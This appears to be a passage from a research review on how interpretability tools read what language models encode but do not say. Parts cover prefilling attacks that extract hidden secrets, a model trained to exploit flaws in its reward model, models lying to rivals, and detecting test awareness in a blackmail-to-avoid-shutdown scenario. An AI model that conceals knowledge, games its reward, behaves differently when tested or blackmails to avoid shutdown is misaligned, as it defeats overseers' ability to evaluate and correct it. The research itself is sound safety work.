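If many answers depend on one stored item, a model may be able to reach that item from some questions but not others. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens by testing 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, collecting over 4 million answers.

To decide whether a model encodes a fact, they gave it the article's text up to the point where the answer appears, typically about 100 words, and had it complete the sentence. In a second version, a question replaced the unfinished sentence. The model gave eight answers to each version. If $c$ of them were correct and $i$ incorrect, its grade was

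$$g = \frac{c}{c+i}$$

The model counted as encoding a fact if its grade was above 0.5 on either version. It counted as knowing the fact if its grade was above 0.5 on all four questions asked without the surrounding text. Two questions followed the direction of the original sentence (where did Oasis play their first gig?) and two reversed it (which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk?).

The strongest models tested, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, encoded 95–98% of the facts but could not directly recall 26–34% of them. When the models could "think", meaning write out intermediate text before answering, the share they could not recall fell to 11–12%. Between 10 and 20% of all facts were accessible only with thinking.

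Part of the gap between encoding and recall comes from the definitions, since encoding requires only one success out of two, while knowing requires four out of four. A model that passed each question with a probability of 0.9, independently of the others, would count as encoding $1 - 0.1^2 = 99\%$ of the facts but knowing only $0.9^4 = 66\%$. These figures are close to the real ones. Results on questions about the same fact are not independent, so the real effect must be smaller, and Calderon and colleagues chose the asymmetry deliberately because they think knowledge should hold up under rewording. Still, the gap by itself is weak evidence for a large store of inaccessible facts.

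The comparisons between groups are better evidence. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least visited fifth, a difference of 5 percentage points. Of the facts it encoded, it directly recalled 84.6% of those from the most visited pages and 63.3% of those from the least visited, a difference of 21 points. The same definitions apply to both groups, so they can't easily explain why obscurity lowers recall so much more than encoding.

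Rewording the questions made no significant difference in any of 104 statistical tests, but reversing them did. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of encoded facts when asked in the original direction and 74% in reverse. In Davies's terms, answers to different phrasings of a question behave as if they had a common cause, and answers in the two directions do so to a lesser degree.

Calderon and colleagues go further and argue that models store the reversed link, because reverse questions were no harder than direct ones in multiple-choice form. That doesn't follow, because when "Oasis" is among the options, a model can start from Oasis and check whether the forward link leads to the Boardwalk. The result is compatible with the claim by Lampinen and colleagues that the weights generally don't encode the reversed fact.

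### Why thinking helps

In models trained to think before answering, thinking enabled them to correctly give 40–65% of the facts they encoded but could not directly recall, and only 5–20% of those they hadn't encoded. Calderon and colleagues consider three explanations. The first is that thinking produces more varied answers, so that one of them is right by luck, but the models became more consistent. The second is that thinking lets a model infer the answer from other facts. The third is that thinking helps the model retrieve the fact itself, which they favour because the facts are simple and require no chain of deductions. As they acknowledge, a model that hasn't encoded a fact may also lack the related facts needed to infer it, so the difference in rates partly fits the second explanation too.

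Ma and Hewitt (2026) suggest in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* that listing Australia's major cities and thinking about purpose-built capitals could help a model recall that Canberra is the capital. Each word a model writes becomes part of its input, so by thinking it can create the conditions that activate stored information.

Ma and Hewitt's results are less clear-cut than the example. They rewarded GPT-OSS-20B, an open model with 20 billion parameters, for correct answers to trivia questions. Its score rose from 60.1% to 70.0% on new trivia questions, and from 30.7% to 34.9% on a separate set of questions that people had typed into Google. But its reasoning didn't look much better. On many of the questions it newly got right, it reached the correct answer sooner, and they say that it sometimes seems "to just guess more accurately". They doubt that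 one can cleanly separate better reasoning from better judgement about which answer to trust.

### Does a cue retrieve the answer or help the model guess it?

A person with a name on the tip of the tongue can often produce it after hearing its first sound. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, tried the equivalent on 16 open models. They started the model's reply with the first token of the correct answer and let the model continue. They focused on answers of at least two tokens, because the cue would give away a one-token answer completely. The cue corrected between a fifth and a half of a model's errors, depending on the model.

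The cue may give the answer away. A model told that the host of the 1900 Olympics begins with "P" could say "Paris" without having stored anything about 1900. It would be using other stored information, such as which cities have hosted the Games.

Several of the controls don't rule out the possibility that the model was only guessing. A random first token lowered accuracy by 22.7 points on average, and a plausible but wrong one lowered it by 7–15 points. A neutral opening ("Given the question, my answer is:") changed it by less than a point. These results show that the content of the cue matters, but it would also matter if the model were guessing, because a correct first letter would improve its guesses and a wrong one would make them worse.

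Two other controls are more informative. In the first, Sok and colleagues counted how many answers in the dataset begin with the same token. If cues worked only by narrowing the options, a token that fits a single answer should help most. For questions where the correct opening was not among the model's own likely ones, they compared the result with the cue to the best result the model could get from its own openings. Cues that fit one answer did better by about 8 points. Cues shared by 2 to 20 answers did better by 10–16 points, although they can't identify the answer alone. The advantage nearly vanished for cues shared by more than 20 answers. The dataset is only a rough guide to the answers a model might consider, and answers with unusual openings may just be more obscure.

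The second control gave each question two cues, its own and one from another question of the same type. For an Olympic host city, these might be "P" for Paris and "L" for London. The pairs were matched so that the model had considered both openings about equally likely. Both cues made the four models tested abandon their original answers at similar rates, so a changed answer is not evidence of recall. But the models continued more confidently from the correct cue in 60–67% of cases, where chance would be 50%. This would happen if the models recognised the right opening on 20–33% of the questions and were at chance on the others. The control covers only questions where the model had not favoured the right opening itself, and for at least a minority of these, the weights seem to hold some information about the particular question.

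Sok and colleagues also compared cueing with thinking in two Llama models. They had each model write out its reasoning sixteen times per question and counted an error as rescued if any attempt reached the right answer. The cue corrected about 60% of the errors that thinking rescued, but only 27% of the others in the smaller model and 34% in the larger. They treat rescue by thinking as a sign that the model encodes the fact. They attribute this criterion to Calderon and colleagues, but that group's own test of encoding excludes thinking. One success in sixteen attempts is also a lenient standard. Both methods would tend to correct errors on questions that are easy to guess, so the overlap could arise without any retrieval.

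A cue from someone who already knows the answer is a strange condition for activating stored information, though a user could easily give a similar hint. The models could rarely find the right opening unaided. Sok and colleagues had an 8-billion-parameter model try 36 possible first characters for its answer to each question. At least one of the resulting answers was correct for two-thirds of the questions, but the model was usually more confident in the wrong opening it had chosen itself.

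Both recall studies examined only what the models wrote, so neither can show that a cue, a line of reasoning and the original Wikipedia passage all lead to the same stored item. Davies's criterion suggests editing the fact inside the model and checking whether the cued answer, the reasoned answer and the completed sentence all change together.

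## How do researchers read what a network holds but does not say?

Researchers translate a model's activations into a readable form, such as a yes or no, a list of words or a paragraph, to learn what the model holds without relying on what it writes. Simple tools miss a great deal, but powerful ones may add information that the model never had. The tools described here all read activations, so they can find a stored disposition only when some input has at least partly activated it.

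### Linear probes and control tasks

A linear probe takes one activation $x$ and returns the probability that some fact holds, for example that the text is in French:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w \cdot x + b)}}$$

The experimenter finds the direction $w$ and the constant $b$ by training the probe on texts with known answers. This assumes that the fact corresponds to a direction and that the experimenter knows which fact to look for.

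A probe can also memorise its training labels instead of finding anything in the model. If the residual stream has 4,096 numbers, a linear probe can fit almost any assignment of "yes" and "no" to 4,000 activations. Testing the probe on new sentences doesn't fully solve the problem, because words from the training sentences recur and the probe may have memorised an answer for each word.

In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks to measure how much of a probe's accuracy comes from the probe's own learning rather than from the model. The experimenter gives every word a random label and trains the same kind of probe to predict it. Nothing in the model's training would lead it to represent random labels, so any success is due to the probe. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. For example, a probe that scored 95% on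 parts of speech and 60% on random labels would have a selectivity of 35 points. If it scored 92% on the random labels, the 95% would be weak evidence that the model represents parts of speech. High selectivity does not show that the model uses the information.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder takes an activation and returns a short list of features from its dictionary, each with a strength. It needs no labelled examples, so it can reveal something nobody thought to look for. Researchers who use it assume that an activation is roughly the sum of a few directions.

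The list means little until someone names the features. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) points out that training doesn't provide names, because it rewards only accurate reconstruction. A person or a language model names each feature afterwards by looking at the texts that activate it most, so the name may not fit other texts.

Some features are active on so much text that they reveal little about any particular passage. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, therefore ranked features by

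$$\text{score}(f) = \bar{a}_f \cdot \log\frac{1}{d_f}$$

where $\bar{a}_f$ is the feature's average activation on the chosen tokens and $d_f$ is how often it is active in a large body of text. With an average activation of 2, a feature that is active half the time scores 1.4, and one that is active once in 10,000 tokens scores 18.4.

### The logit lens and the Jacobian lens

The logit lens applies the model's unembedding directly to an activation from a middle layer, skipping the remaining layers, to produce a ranking of the whole vocabulary. The method requires no training, but it is unreliable in early layers, which encode words differently from the last layer.

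The Jacobian lens corrects for the difference. A Jacobian is a table of derivatives. In this case, it records how much each number in the final residual stream would change if each number in the residual stream at layer $\ell$ changed slightly. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* defines the lens by averaging these tables:

$$J_\ell = \underset{s \le t}{\text{mean}}\ \frac{\partial z_t}{\partial h_{\ell,s}}$$

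Here $h_{\ell,s}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and position $s$, and $z_t$ is the final residual stream at position $t$. The mean covers every position $s$, every position $t$ from there onwards, and a thousand prompts. To read an activation $h_\ell$, the researchers multiply it by $J_\ell$ and then apply the model's own output steps:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}(W_U\, \text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell))$$

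Here norm rescales the vector, $W_U$ is the unembedding and softmax converts the scores into proportions. If $J_\ell$ left every vector unchanged, this would be the logit lens.

The averaging matters because a derivative from a single prompt mixes what an activation generally disposes the model to say with the use the model has for it in that prompt. Suppose a prompt asks whether Paris is in France. Strengthening a "France" direction there might mainly promote the word "yes". In a question about Berlin, it might promote "no" instead. Some invented effects on two logits show what averaging does:

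| Prompt | Effect on "yes" | Effect on "France" |
|---|---|---|
| Is Paris in France? | +0.9 | +0.2 |
| Is Berlin in France? | −0.7 | +0.6 |
| A travel article | 0 | +0.7 |
| Average | +0.07 | +0.5 |

The link to "yes" nearly disappears, but the link to "France" remains. The same cancellation makes the lens miss directions whose effects are strong but vary across contexts. The lens also treats the rest of the model as linear and can identify only concepts that fit in one token.

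In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 copied a sentence about a painting after being told to concentrate on citrus fruits. In the middle of the word "crookedly", the lens ranked "orange" first across a range of layers, then switched to the rest of "crookedly" in the last few. The lens's output is mostly noise in roughly the first third of the model. The tuned lens, an alternative, uses a separate map for each layer, trained to predict the model's output. According to the same paper, it tends to skip ahead to the answer and miss the intermediate steps.

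### Activation Oracles

Probes and lenses return numbers and words. An Activation Oracle returns a written answer to any question about an activation. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, made one by further training a copy of the model they wanted to study. The oracle's prompt contains a layer number, a row of placeholder tokens and a question, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" After the oracle's second layer, the researchers add each activation $v_i$ to the oracle's own residual stream $h_i$ at a placeholder, scaled to the same length:

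$$h_i' = h_i + \|h_i\|\,\frac{v_i}{\|v_i\|}$$

The oracle then writes its answer in the usual way. It was trained on about a million examples with known answers. In 600,000 of them, it predicted the words before or after the place where an activation came from. Another 336,000 were yes-or-no questions about a text, and 64,000 were about instructions that the studied model had received, such as to act like a pirate. The method relies on this skill carrying over to questions whose answers nobody knows.

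An oracle is itself a language model, so it can work out an answer that the studied model had not. Anthropic gives the example of a model that has noticed several things about a user without concluding that the user is Irish. An oracle could draw that conclusion itself and report it as the model's. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes a related problem, text inversion, in which an oracle reconstructs the surrounding text from the activation and answers from that, as any reader of the text could.

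Karvonen and colleagues tested oracles on facts that were not in the prompt. They trained models on biographies of 100 invented people, then gave them a prompt containing only a person's name and asked the oracle about that person's favourite food, sport and so on. They had shuffled these facts among the people, so a name gave no hint of the answer. Oracles for the open models were right about 14% of the time, compared with about 5% for a copy of the model with no oracle training. The oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 was right 35% of the time. Reconstructing the prompt can't explain these results, but most answers were wrong. The oracles also answer when they have little evidence, because they were not trained to express uncertainty.

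A name alone may activate few of the facts. The models trained on the biographies correctly answered over 80% of open questions about these people but only about 55% of yes-or-no questions, where guessing gives 50%.

### Models trained to keep a secret

Cywiński and colleagues created a better test by training three kinds of model to use a piece of information while refusing to reveal it:

- The first gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", without ever writing it.
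- The second follows an instruction that appears in its prompt in an encoded form (Base64), such as to reply as a telegram, but won't reveal what the instruction is.
- The third gives advice that fits a user of one gender, for example on how much iron to eat, but denies knowing the user's gender.

A small language model then acted as an auditor, trying to guess the secret from a prompt, the secret-keeper's reply and the output of one tool. Black-box methods need no access to the secret-keeper's internals. Prefilling starts the secret-keeper's reply with words like "My secret is:" and lets the model continue. In the user-persona method, the secret-keeper writes the user's side of the conversation, where its training in secrecy may not apply. Many-shot prompting shows it a series of conversations in which an assistant gives secrets away.

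The table gives the results for prompts with direct demands for the secret. The word and gender figures are percentages of correct guesses, and the instruction figures are similarity scores out of 100 for the best of five guesses. The last row comes from Karvonen and colleagues, who asked their oracle about the same kinds of model.

| Method | Access to internals | Secret word | Hidden instruction | User's gender |
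|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt and reply only | No | 1.1 | 13.4 | 50.5 |
| Many-shot prompting | No | 1.5 | 18.0 | 56.1 |
| More random word choice | No | 1.6 | 23.0 | 59.8 |
| Prefilling | No | 4.3 | 95.9 | 95.5 |
| User persona | No | 7.2 | 96.8 | 97.7 |
| Noise added to activations | Yes | 1.4 | 16.8 | 57.1 |
| Prefilling plus noise | Yes | 4.7 | 92.3 | 95.1 |
| Logit lens | Yes | 4.1 | 21.4 | 66.2 |
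| Words most similar to the activation | Yes | 2.8 | 52.2 | 57.9 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature descriptions | Yes | 1.4 | 26.3 | 87.0 |
| Sparse autoencoder, words closest to features | Yes | 2.9 | 42.5 | 60.7 |
| Activation Oracle | Yes | 21 | 59 | 97 |

Comparisons with the oracle are rough because it answered directly instead of passing its output to a small auditor. Karvonen and colleagues also tested 20 secret words instead of three and used the better of two questions for each task.

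The best methods for uncovering the instruction and the gender got the model to reveal them in its output. Reading the internals would be more useful with a model that resisted prefilling, which these models did not. No single internal tool was best in every case. Among those that Cywiński and colleagues tried, feature descriptions were the best for the gender and among the worst for the instruction.

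Nearly every method failed to recover the secret word. Cywiński and colleagues think this is because a model can refuse to reveal the word without computing it, in which case the activations may not contain it. The results for ordinary requests, such as "Hint me", support this explanation. The auditor guessed the word 42.1% of the time from the hint alone and 84.0% of the time from the hint plus the logit lens. When the researchers applied the same tools to the original model, which had no secret, as a control, the auditor's success fell to between 9 and 30%. The gain therefore came from the activations of the model with the secret, not from the auditor having more words to choose from.

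In this report's terms, the secret word is a stored disposition. A request for a hint activates it, but a demand to reveal it mostly doesn't. The oracle's 21% result suggests that even a demand leaves some trace of the word. The oracle started from the original model, so its weights did not contain the secret.

The token positions researchers read from can matter as much as the tool they use. An oracle with narrower training found 4.4% of the secret words when it received activations from the whole prompt, and 21.6% when it received only the activation at the token that opens the assistant's turn. In a real audit, researchers don't know the answer in advance, so they can't check which position works best.

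Oracles can sometimes detect a model's training from its activations on an unrelated prompt. Karvonen and colleagues trained six models on bad advice about finance, medicine or extreme sports, and had each write a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist. They gave the oracle the difference between each model's activations on this task and the original model's. An auditing agent that used the oracle's answers could usually identify the subject of the training, about as well as an agent with an earlier tool, but it did not usually work out that the advice was bad.

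### Natural language autoencoders

An oracle needs a question. A natural language autoencoder, or NLA, takes a single activation and describes it without being asked anything in particular. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built NLAs from two copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives the activation in place of a word and writes four or five short passages. The second, the reconstructor, reads only those passages and tries to rebuild the activation. Training rewards the verbalizer when the rebuilt activation $\hat{h}$ is close to the original $h$. The overall score is the fraction of variance explained:

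$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\hat{h}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\bar{h}\|^2}$$

Always guessing the average activation $\bar{h}$ scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. The NLAs for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

NLAs can suggest explanations that nobody would have thought to look for. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian. The NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian before the first plausible cue in the text, the word "vodka". The researchers suspected faulty training data and found prompts that had been translated into English but paired with replies left in the original language.

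A description can score well without being true or even readable. The descriptions are readable because the verbalizer starts training by imitating Claude's summaries of the text and is penalized for drifting too far from their style. Šekrst and Geld conclude that a good score shows only that a description identifies the activation. A library shelf mark also identifies a book without describing its contents. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) notes that users nevertheless rely mainly on this score.

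*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a false description that could still help reconstruction. The source text says a performer's real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell. The NLA's description gives the real name as Kristopher Ellis, then Scott Gellell, then Tracy Ellzell. All three are wrong, but they convey that the text gives somebody's real name, which is probably much of what the reconstructor needs.

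Lek and colleagues also show that a true description can earn nothing. Scale every activation to length 1 and let $\mu$ be the average of all the activations that fit a description. The smallest expected error is then

$$2 - 2\|\mu\|$$

Suppose the activation is equally likely to point left, right, up or down. The four directions average to zero, so the lowest possible error is 2. The description "horizontal" rules out half the options, but left and right also average to zero, so the error is still 2. The proposed remedy is to give the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation as well, so that ruling out options improves its guess. In tests, this kept most of the gain in useful information and limited the growth of invented content.

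### How much of a description is invented?

NLA descriptions often contain invented content. Lek and colleagues checked descriptions from the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models and found that between 76 and 93% of the claims had no support in the source text or contradicted it. When they trained three NLAs themselves, unsupported claims and writing defects increased as reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had also found a substantial rate of false claims, but that rate stayed roughly flat during training.

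The descriptions were still informative. From a description alone, another model could pick the text's true continuation out of ten candidates 97 to 99% of the time. A claim that the text doesn't support may also be accurate about the activation. For example, a description may mention a king because the model being described expects one in the next sentence. But a reader can't tell such a claim from an invented one.

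Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran several checks on their own tool:

- They reworded the descriptions, shuffled them and translated them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so the two models were probably not using a hidden code.
- They deleted one claim at a time. Deleting true claims hurt reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to settle individual cases.
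- They compared descriptions of neighbouring tokens and found that claims repeated across several tokens were more often true.
- They compared broad claims with specific ones. The NLA was more reliable about the theme of a text, such as Korean dynastic history, than about names and quotations.

They recommend reading the descriptions for themes and confirming anything important by other means. These checks all concern claims about the text, which anyone can look up, so they don't measure how often claims about the model's reasoning are true.

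Researchers can test such a claim by editing it. Claude Opus 4.6 was about to end a rhyming couplet with "rabbit", and the NLA's description reflected this. The researchers changed the description to fit "mouse", converted both versions into activations, and added the difference between them to the model's state. The model then dropped "rabbit", but it produced clean rhymes on "mouse" or "house" only about half the time. Adding the difference can therefore affect the rhyme. Šekrst and Geld add that the difference carries the content of the edit, so the model may be responding to it much as it would to a new instruction.

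A description could also come from the verbalizer's own weights rather than from the activation. In another test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to exploit known flaws in the model that scored its answers. Haiku had learned of these flaws from documents about an invented Oxford study. Auditing agents equipped with an NLA could discover this without seeing the training data, and some descriptions named the study. But the verbalizer began as a copy of the same version of Haiku, so it had learned from the same documents. However, an NLA for a later layer didn't mention the scoring model, which suggests that the activation matters too.

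In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested whether NLAs reveal information that a model can't report. They asked Qwen3-8B to infer an author's age or native language, or when a book was written. For almost all of the 32 ways they worded the question, the model did better when given NLA descriptions of its activations than when given the text. This suggests that the activations contained information the model couldn't report, though the verbalizer, the part of the NLA that writes the descriptions, may have done some of the inferring.

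Their results were less encouraging for questions about what a model would do under other conditions. They gave the model multiple-choice questions in which a mark beside one option misled it, and used the NLA to judge whether the mark had caused the wrong answer. Neither longer training nor a better design raised the NLA's score after the early stages. They also cite an experiment in which NLAs and other tools did not help predict whether an edit to the prompt would change a model's behaviour. This is a serious limit for the study of latent states, which are defined by what a model would do under other conditions.

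Bazzani and Mossing reduced a verbalizer's false claims by briefly rewarding accuracy at the end of training. When they rewarded accuracy throughout training, the verbalizer avoided errors by making vague claims.

### Did Claude Opus 4.6 know it was being tested?

A model that recognises a safety test may behave differently than it would in ordinary use. Researchers usually notice this recognition only if the model writes about it. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used an NLA to look for signs of it that the model had not put into words. In one test, the model learns that an engineer named Kyle will shut it down and that Kyle is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him. In the transcript from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the model declines to do so and never mentions a test, but the NLA's description of its activations includes the words "this feels like a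 constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

To measure this more widely, they took 50 random tokens from each reply and had another model grade the NLA's description at each one. If any of the 50 descriptions referred to a test, they counted the transcript as aware. The model's grades matched the researchers' on 97% of 186 hand-graded descriptions. In ordinary coding sessions, 2 of 50 transcripts (4%) counted as aware, and both were about designing evaluations. The rate was above 5% on 10 of the 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the evaluated model never wrote about being tested.

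Under the any-of-50 rule, one positive description is enough to flag a transcript, so a small error rate per description can flag many transcripts. If the descriptions were independent, one false alarm per 1,000 descriptions would flag 4.9% of transcripts, and a rate below one in 200 would flag 20%. A score of 20% therefore doesn't mean that the model thinks it is being tested a fifth of the time, and the researchers use the scores only for comparison. The measure also misses cases. On the blackmail test, it flagged fewer transcripts than the model's own written remarks did.

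Nobody can directly observe whether the model believes it is in a test, so the researchers checked whether the measure changed as expected. The measure was higher on evaluations than in ordinary use. It tended to fall when they rewrote the prompts to be more realistic, though several of the differences were within the noise. It also rose when they steered the model towards a direction associated with being tested, and fell when they steered the model away from that direction.

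Šekrst and Geld object that a state representing artificial-looking prompts or the format of a benchmark would pass the same checks. They are right that the checks don't distinguish these states from a belief about being tested. Some of the descriptions that counted as aware, such as "Consistent with swebench task format", may show only that the model recognized a familiar format. But the steering results do connect the state to what the model writes. On the three evaluations with enough awareness to measure, steering away from the direction reduced suspicion in both the model's writing and the NLA's descriptions.

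Evidence from the Jacobian lens suggests that the representations it detects affect a model's behaviour. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that words such as "fake" and "fictional" sometimes appeared in the lens output during safety tests. When the researchers removed the corresponding representations, the model sometimes showed harmful tendencies it had not shown before.

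## Why can information be readable yet have no effect?

Pushing a model's activations along the direction a probe reads can leave the output unchanged, even when the probe is almost perfect. Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, found this in Pythia, a family of language models released with copies saved throughout training. Xun tested six of the models, with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, on four types of task at eight points in training between steps 1,000 and 143,000.

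The probes had an AUROC of at least 0.99 in every model from training step 1,000 onwards. AUROC is the chance that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Xun then added the probe's direction to the activation the probe reads and measured how much the correct answer's logit rose relative to its strongest rival's. In 43 of the 48 combinations of model and training step, the result was within the range that random directions of the same length produced.

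The information was therefore decodable (an outside reader could recover it), but Xun's pushes did not show that it was causally effective (that changing it changes the output). The models' answers also lagged behind the probes. In the largest model, the AUROC of the answers was 0.52 at step 1,000 and reached 0.91 only at the end of training.

The five exceptions are hard to interpret. In four of them, all within the first 2,000 steps, the push made the correct answer less likely. In the fifth, the largest model at step 8,000, the push made it more likely, but the effect was gone by step 16,000. About two of the 48 results would cross Xun's threshold by chance, so the single positive result is weak evidence of an effect, though the early cluster of negative results may reflect a real one.

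The test was also less sensitive in the larger models. In the two largest, a typical random push moved the score by about 0.03 logits, more than the largest effect found in any model, 0.016 logits. Xun reports that stronger pushes had no more effect. In the largest model at step 1,000, a push of length 1 was already 26 times the activation's usual component along the probe's direction. By the end of training, the same push was less than half the usual component.

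Xun's explanation is that the model encodes the information more and more strongly in its activations while the output relies on it less and less. The component along the probe's direction grew by up to 57 times, but it would also grow if the activations as a whole became larger. A narrower conclusion is safer because Xun made only one kind of edit at one place, and the direction that is best for reading a fact may not be the one the network uses.

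### The best direction for reading can be the wrong one to push

Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, $x_1 = c + n$ and $x_2 = n$, where $c$ is the fact of interest, either 1 or −1, and $n$ is unrelated variation. Subtracting the second number from the first gives $c$ exactly, so a probe along the direction $(1, -1)$ is perfect.

Suppose the rest of the network adds the two numbers, giving an output of $c + 2n$. Pushing the activation along the probe's direction, $(1, -1)$, adds to $x_1$ what it takes from $x_2$, so the output doesn't change. But changing $c$ from −1 to 1 raises the output by 2, so the network does use the fact. The probe uses $(1, -1)$ because that direction cancels the noise, whereas changing the fact moves the activation along $(1, 0)$.

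Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, found a similar mismatch in a game where models report a secret bit (0 or 1) truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation identified the bit perfectly, while one trained only on conversations with allies often ranked the rival conversations backwards. Yet pushing along the worse probe's direction usually had more effect. At layer 32 of one version of Gemma-2-9B, on trials where the bit was 1, reversing a push along the worse probe's direction changed the rate of truthful answers by 45.2 percentage points, compared with 12.5 points for an equally strong push along the better probe's direction.

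The result depended on the layer and the strength of the push. At layers 8 and 16, the two directions were nearly identical and had similar effects. At layer 24, a strong enough push along either one completely controlled the answer. At layer 40, pushing along either had little effect.

Other interventions in the same study show that a failed push is weak evidence that a model ignores a bit. In a model that always lied to rivals, even very strong pushes along the better direction produced almost no truthful answers. Whole-state patching, which copies the entire activation from another run, flipped the answer every time. So something at that location affected the output, but because patching replaces everything there, it can't show that it was the bit. Jayabahu also tried removing the direction, and the answers stayed the same. But a new probe could still read the bit perfectly from what was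 left, so the removal had failed and the unchanged answers were not evidence that the model ignored the bit.

One reason for the mismatch is that many directions can support a good probe. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, asked a small Gemma model questions about real and invented places, including one about the capital of "Norlandia". From layer 5 onwards, a probe separated the two kinds of question perfectly. The researchers then used different methods to build two directions, which were nearly perpendicular even though each separated the questions almost perfectly. Pushing along one made the model invent more answers instead of saying that the place didn't exist, while pushing along the other reduced invented answers, but only from about 70% to 40%.

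In the same model, researchers could use a single direction to both detect and control how the model formatted its output. Without this intervention, the model always wrapped a certain kind of data in code markers. Adding the direction, which came from the model's output weights, removed the markers every time, while none of 100 random directions did. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) similarly found, across 24 pairs of concepts, that steering worked best when the concept already lined up with the output weights.

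A probe may also combine features that affect the model's answers with features that don't. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) used a sparse autoencoder to break a truth probe into features, in a model instructed to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. Removing features that both the probe and the model's answer were sensitive to flipped 13–27% of answers. Removing the same number of features that only the probe was sensitive to flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. When they chose the features on one half of the questions and tested them on the other, the gap between shared and probe-only features narrowed to 12.2% against 8.5%. The probe-only features therefore had a smaller effect on the answers, but still had some.

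Researchers can train a model so that some of the information in it is readable but unused. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, distinguish what a model encodes from what it relies on. For example, a model that screens job applications might encode an applicant's gender without basing its decision on it. They trained an image model on photographs in which the background always matched the type of bird, and penalised it for relying on the background. The model then classified birds well even against a mismatched background, and under some of the penalties a probe could still read what the background was.

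### Capacity, responsiveness and alignment

*Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (Shafran and Geva, 2026) derives a formula for how much a small push promotes a concept. It measures the concept by the total probability of the next tokens that express it, such as "cannot" and "won't" for refusal.

Let $v$ be the push, and let $J$ be the table of derivatives from the activation to the logits. The Jacobian lens averages tables like this over many prompts, but here $J$ belongs to a single context. For a small push, the logits change by about

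$$\Delta z \approx Jv$$

The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. If $p_i$ is the probability of token $i$, it changes by about

$$\Delta p_i \approx p_i\,(\Delta z_i - \overline{\Delta z})$$

where $\overline{\Delta z}$ is the average logit change, weighted by the tokens' probabilities. A token therefore gains probability only if its logit rises by more than the average. Now set $r_i = 1$ for tokens that express the concept and $r_i = 0$ for the rest. Adding up the changes for the concept's tokens gives the covariance between $r$ and $Jv$, and any covariance is the product of two standard deviations and a correlation:

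$$\sum_i r_i\,\Delta p_i \;\approx\; \underbrace{\sigma_p(Jv)}_{\text{capacity}} \times \underbrace{\sigma_p(r)}_{\text{responsiveness}} \times \underbrace{\text{Corr}_p(r, Jv)}_{\text{alignment}}$$

The subscript $p$ means that likely tokens count for more.

- **Capacity** measures how unevenly the push changes the logits. If nothing downstream responds, it is 0. It is also 0 if every logit rises by the same amount, because the probabilities then stay the same.
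- **Responsiveness** measures how much room the context leaves for the concept. If the concept's tokens have a total probability of $P$, it equals $\sqrt{P(1-P)}$, which is close to 0 when the concept is almost impossible or almost certain.
- **Alignment** runs from −1 to 1. It is positive if the push raises the logits of the concept's tokens more than those of other tokens, and negative if it does the opposite.

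In this example, a model can write only "green", "blue" or "red", with probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The concept is green, and a push raises the logit of "green" by 0.1. The average logit change, weighted by probability, is $0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.02$. The change for "green" is 0.08 above that average, so "green" gains about $0.2 \times 0.08 = 0.016$ in probability. The changes for the other two tokens are 0.02 below the average, and together these tokens lose the same amount of probability. The first row of the table gives the three factors for this push, and the other rows change one thing at a time.

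| Case | Probabilities of green, blue, red | Logit changes | Capacity | Responsiveness | Alignment | Change for "green" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective push | 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 | 0.1, 0, 0 | 0.040 | 0.40 | 1 | +0.016 |
| Weak response downstream | 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 | 0.01, 0, 0 | 0.004 | 0.40 | 1 | +0.0016 |
| "Green" is very unlikely | 0.001, 0.499, 0.5 | 0.1, 0, 0 | 0.003 | 0.03 | 1 | +0.0001 |
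| Push promotes "blue" | 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 | 0, 0.1, 0 | 0.046 | 0.40 | −0.33 | −0.006 |

The factors describe different obstacles, but they aren't independent. In the third row, capacity falls along with responsiveness because both depend on the current probabilities.

The formula also narrows the possible explanations of Xun's result. Xun measured logits, so responsiveness, which concerns the step from logits to probabilities, cannot explain it. The pushes must have failed either because later layers barely responded or because they responded in ways that did not favour the right answer, but Xun did not measure which.

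### How often each factor gets in the way

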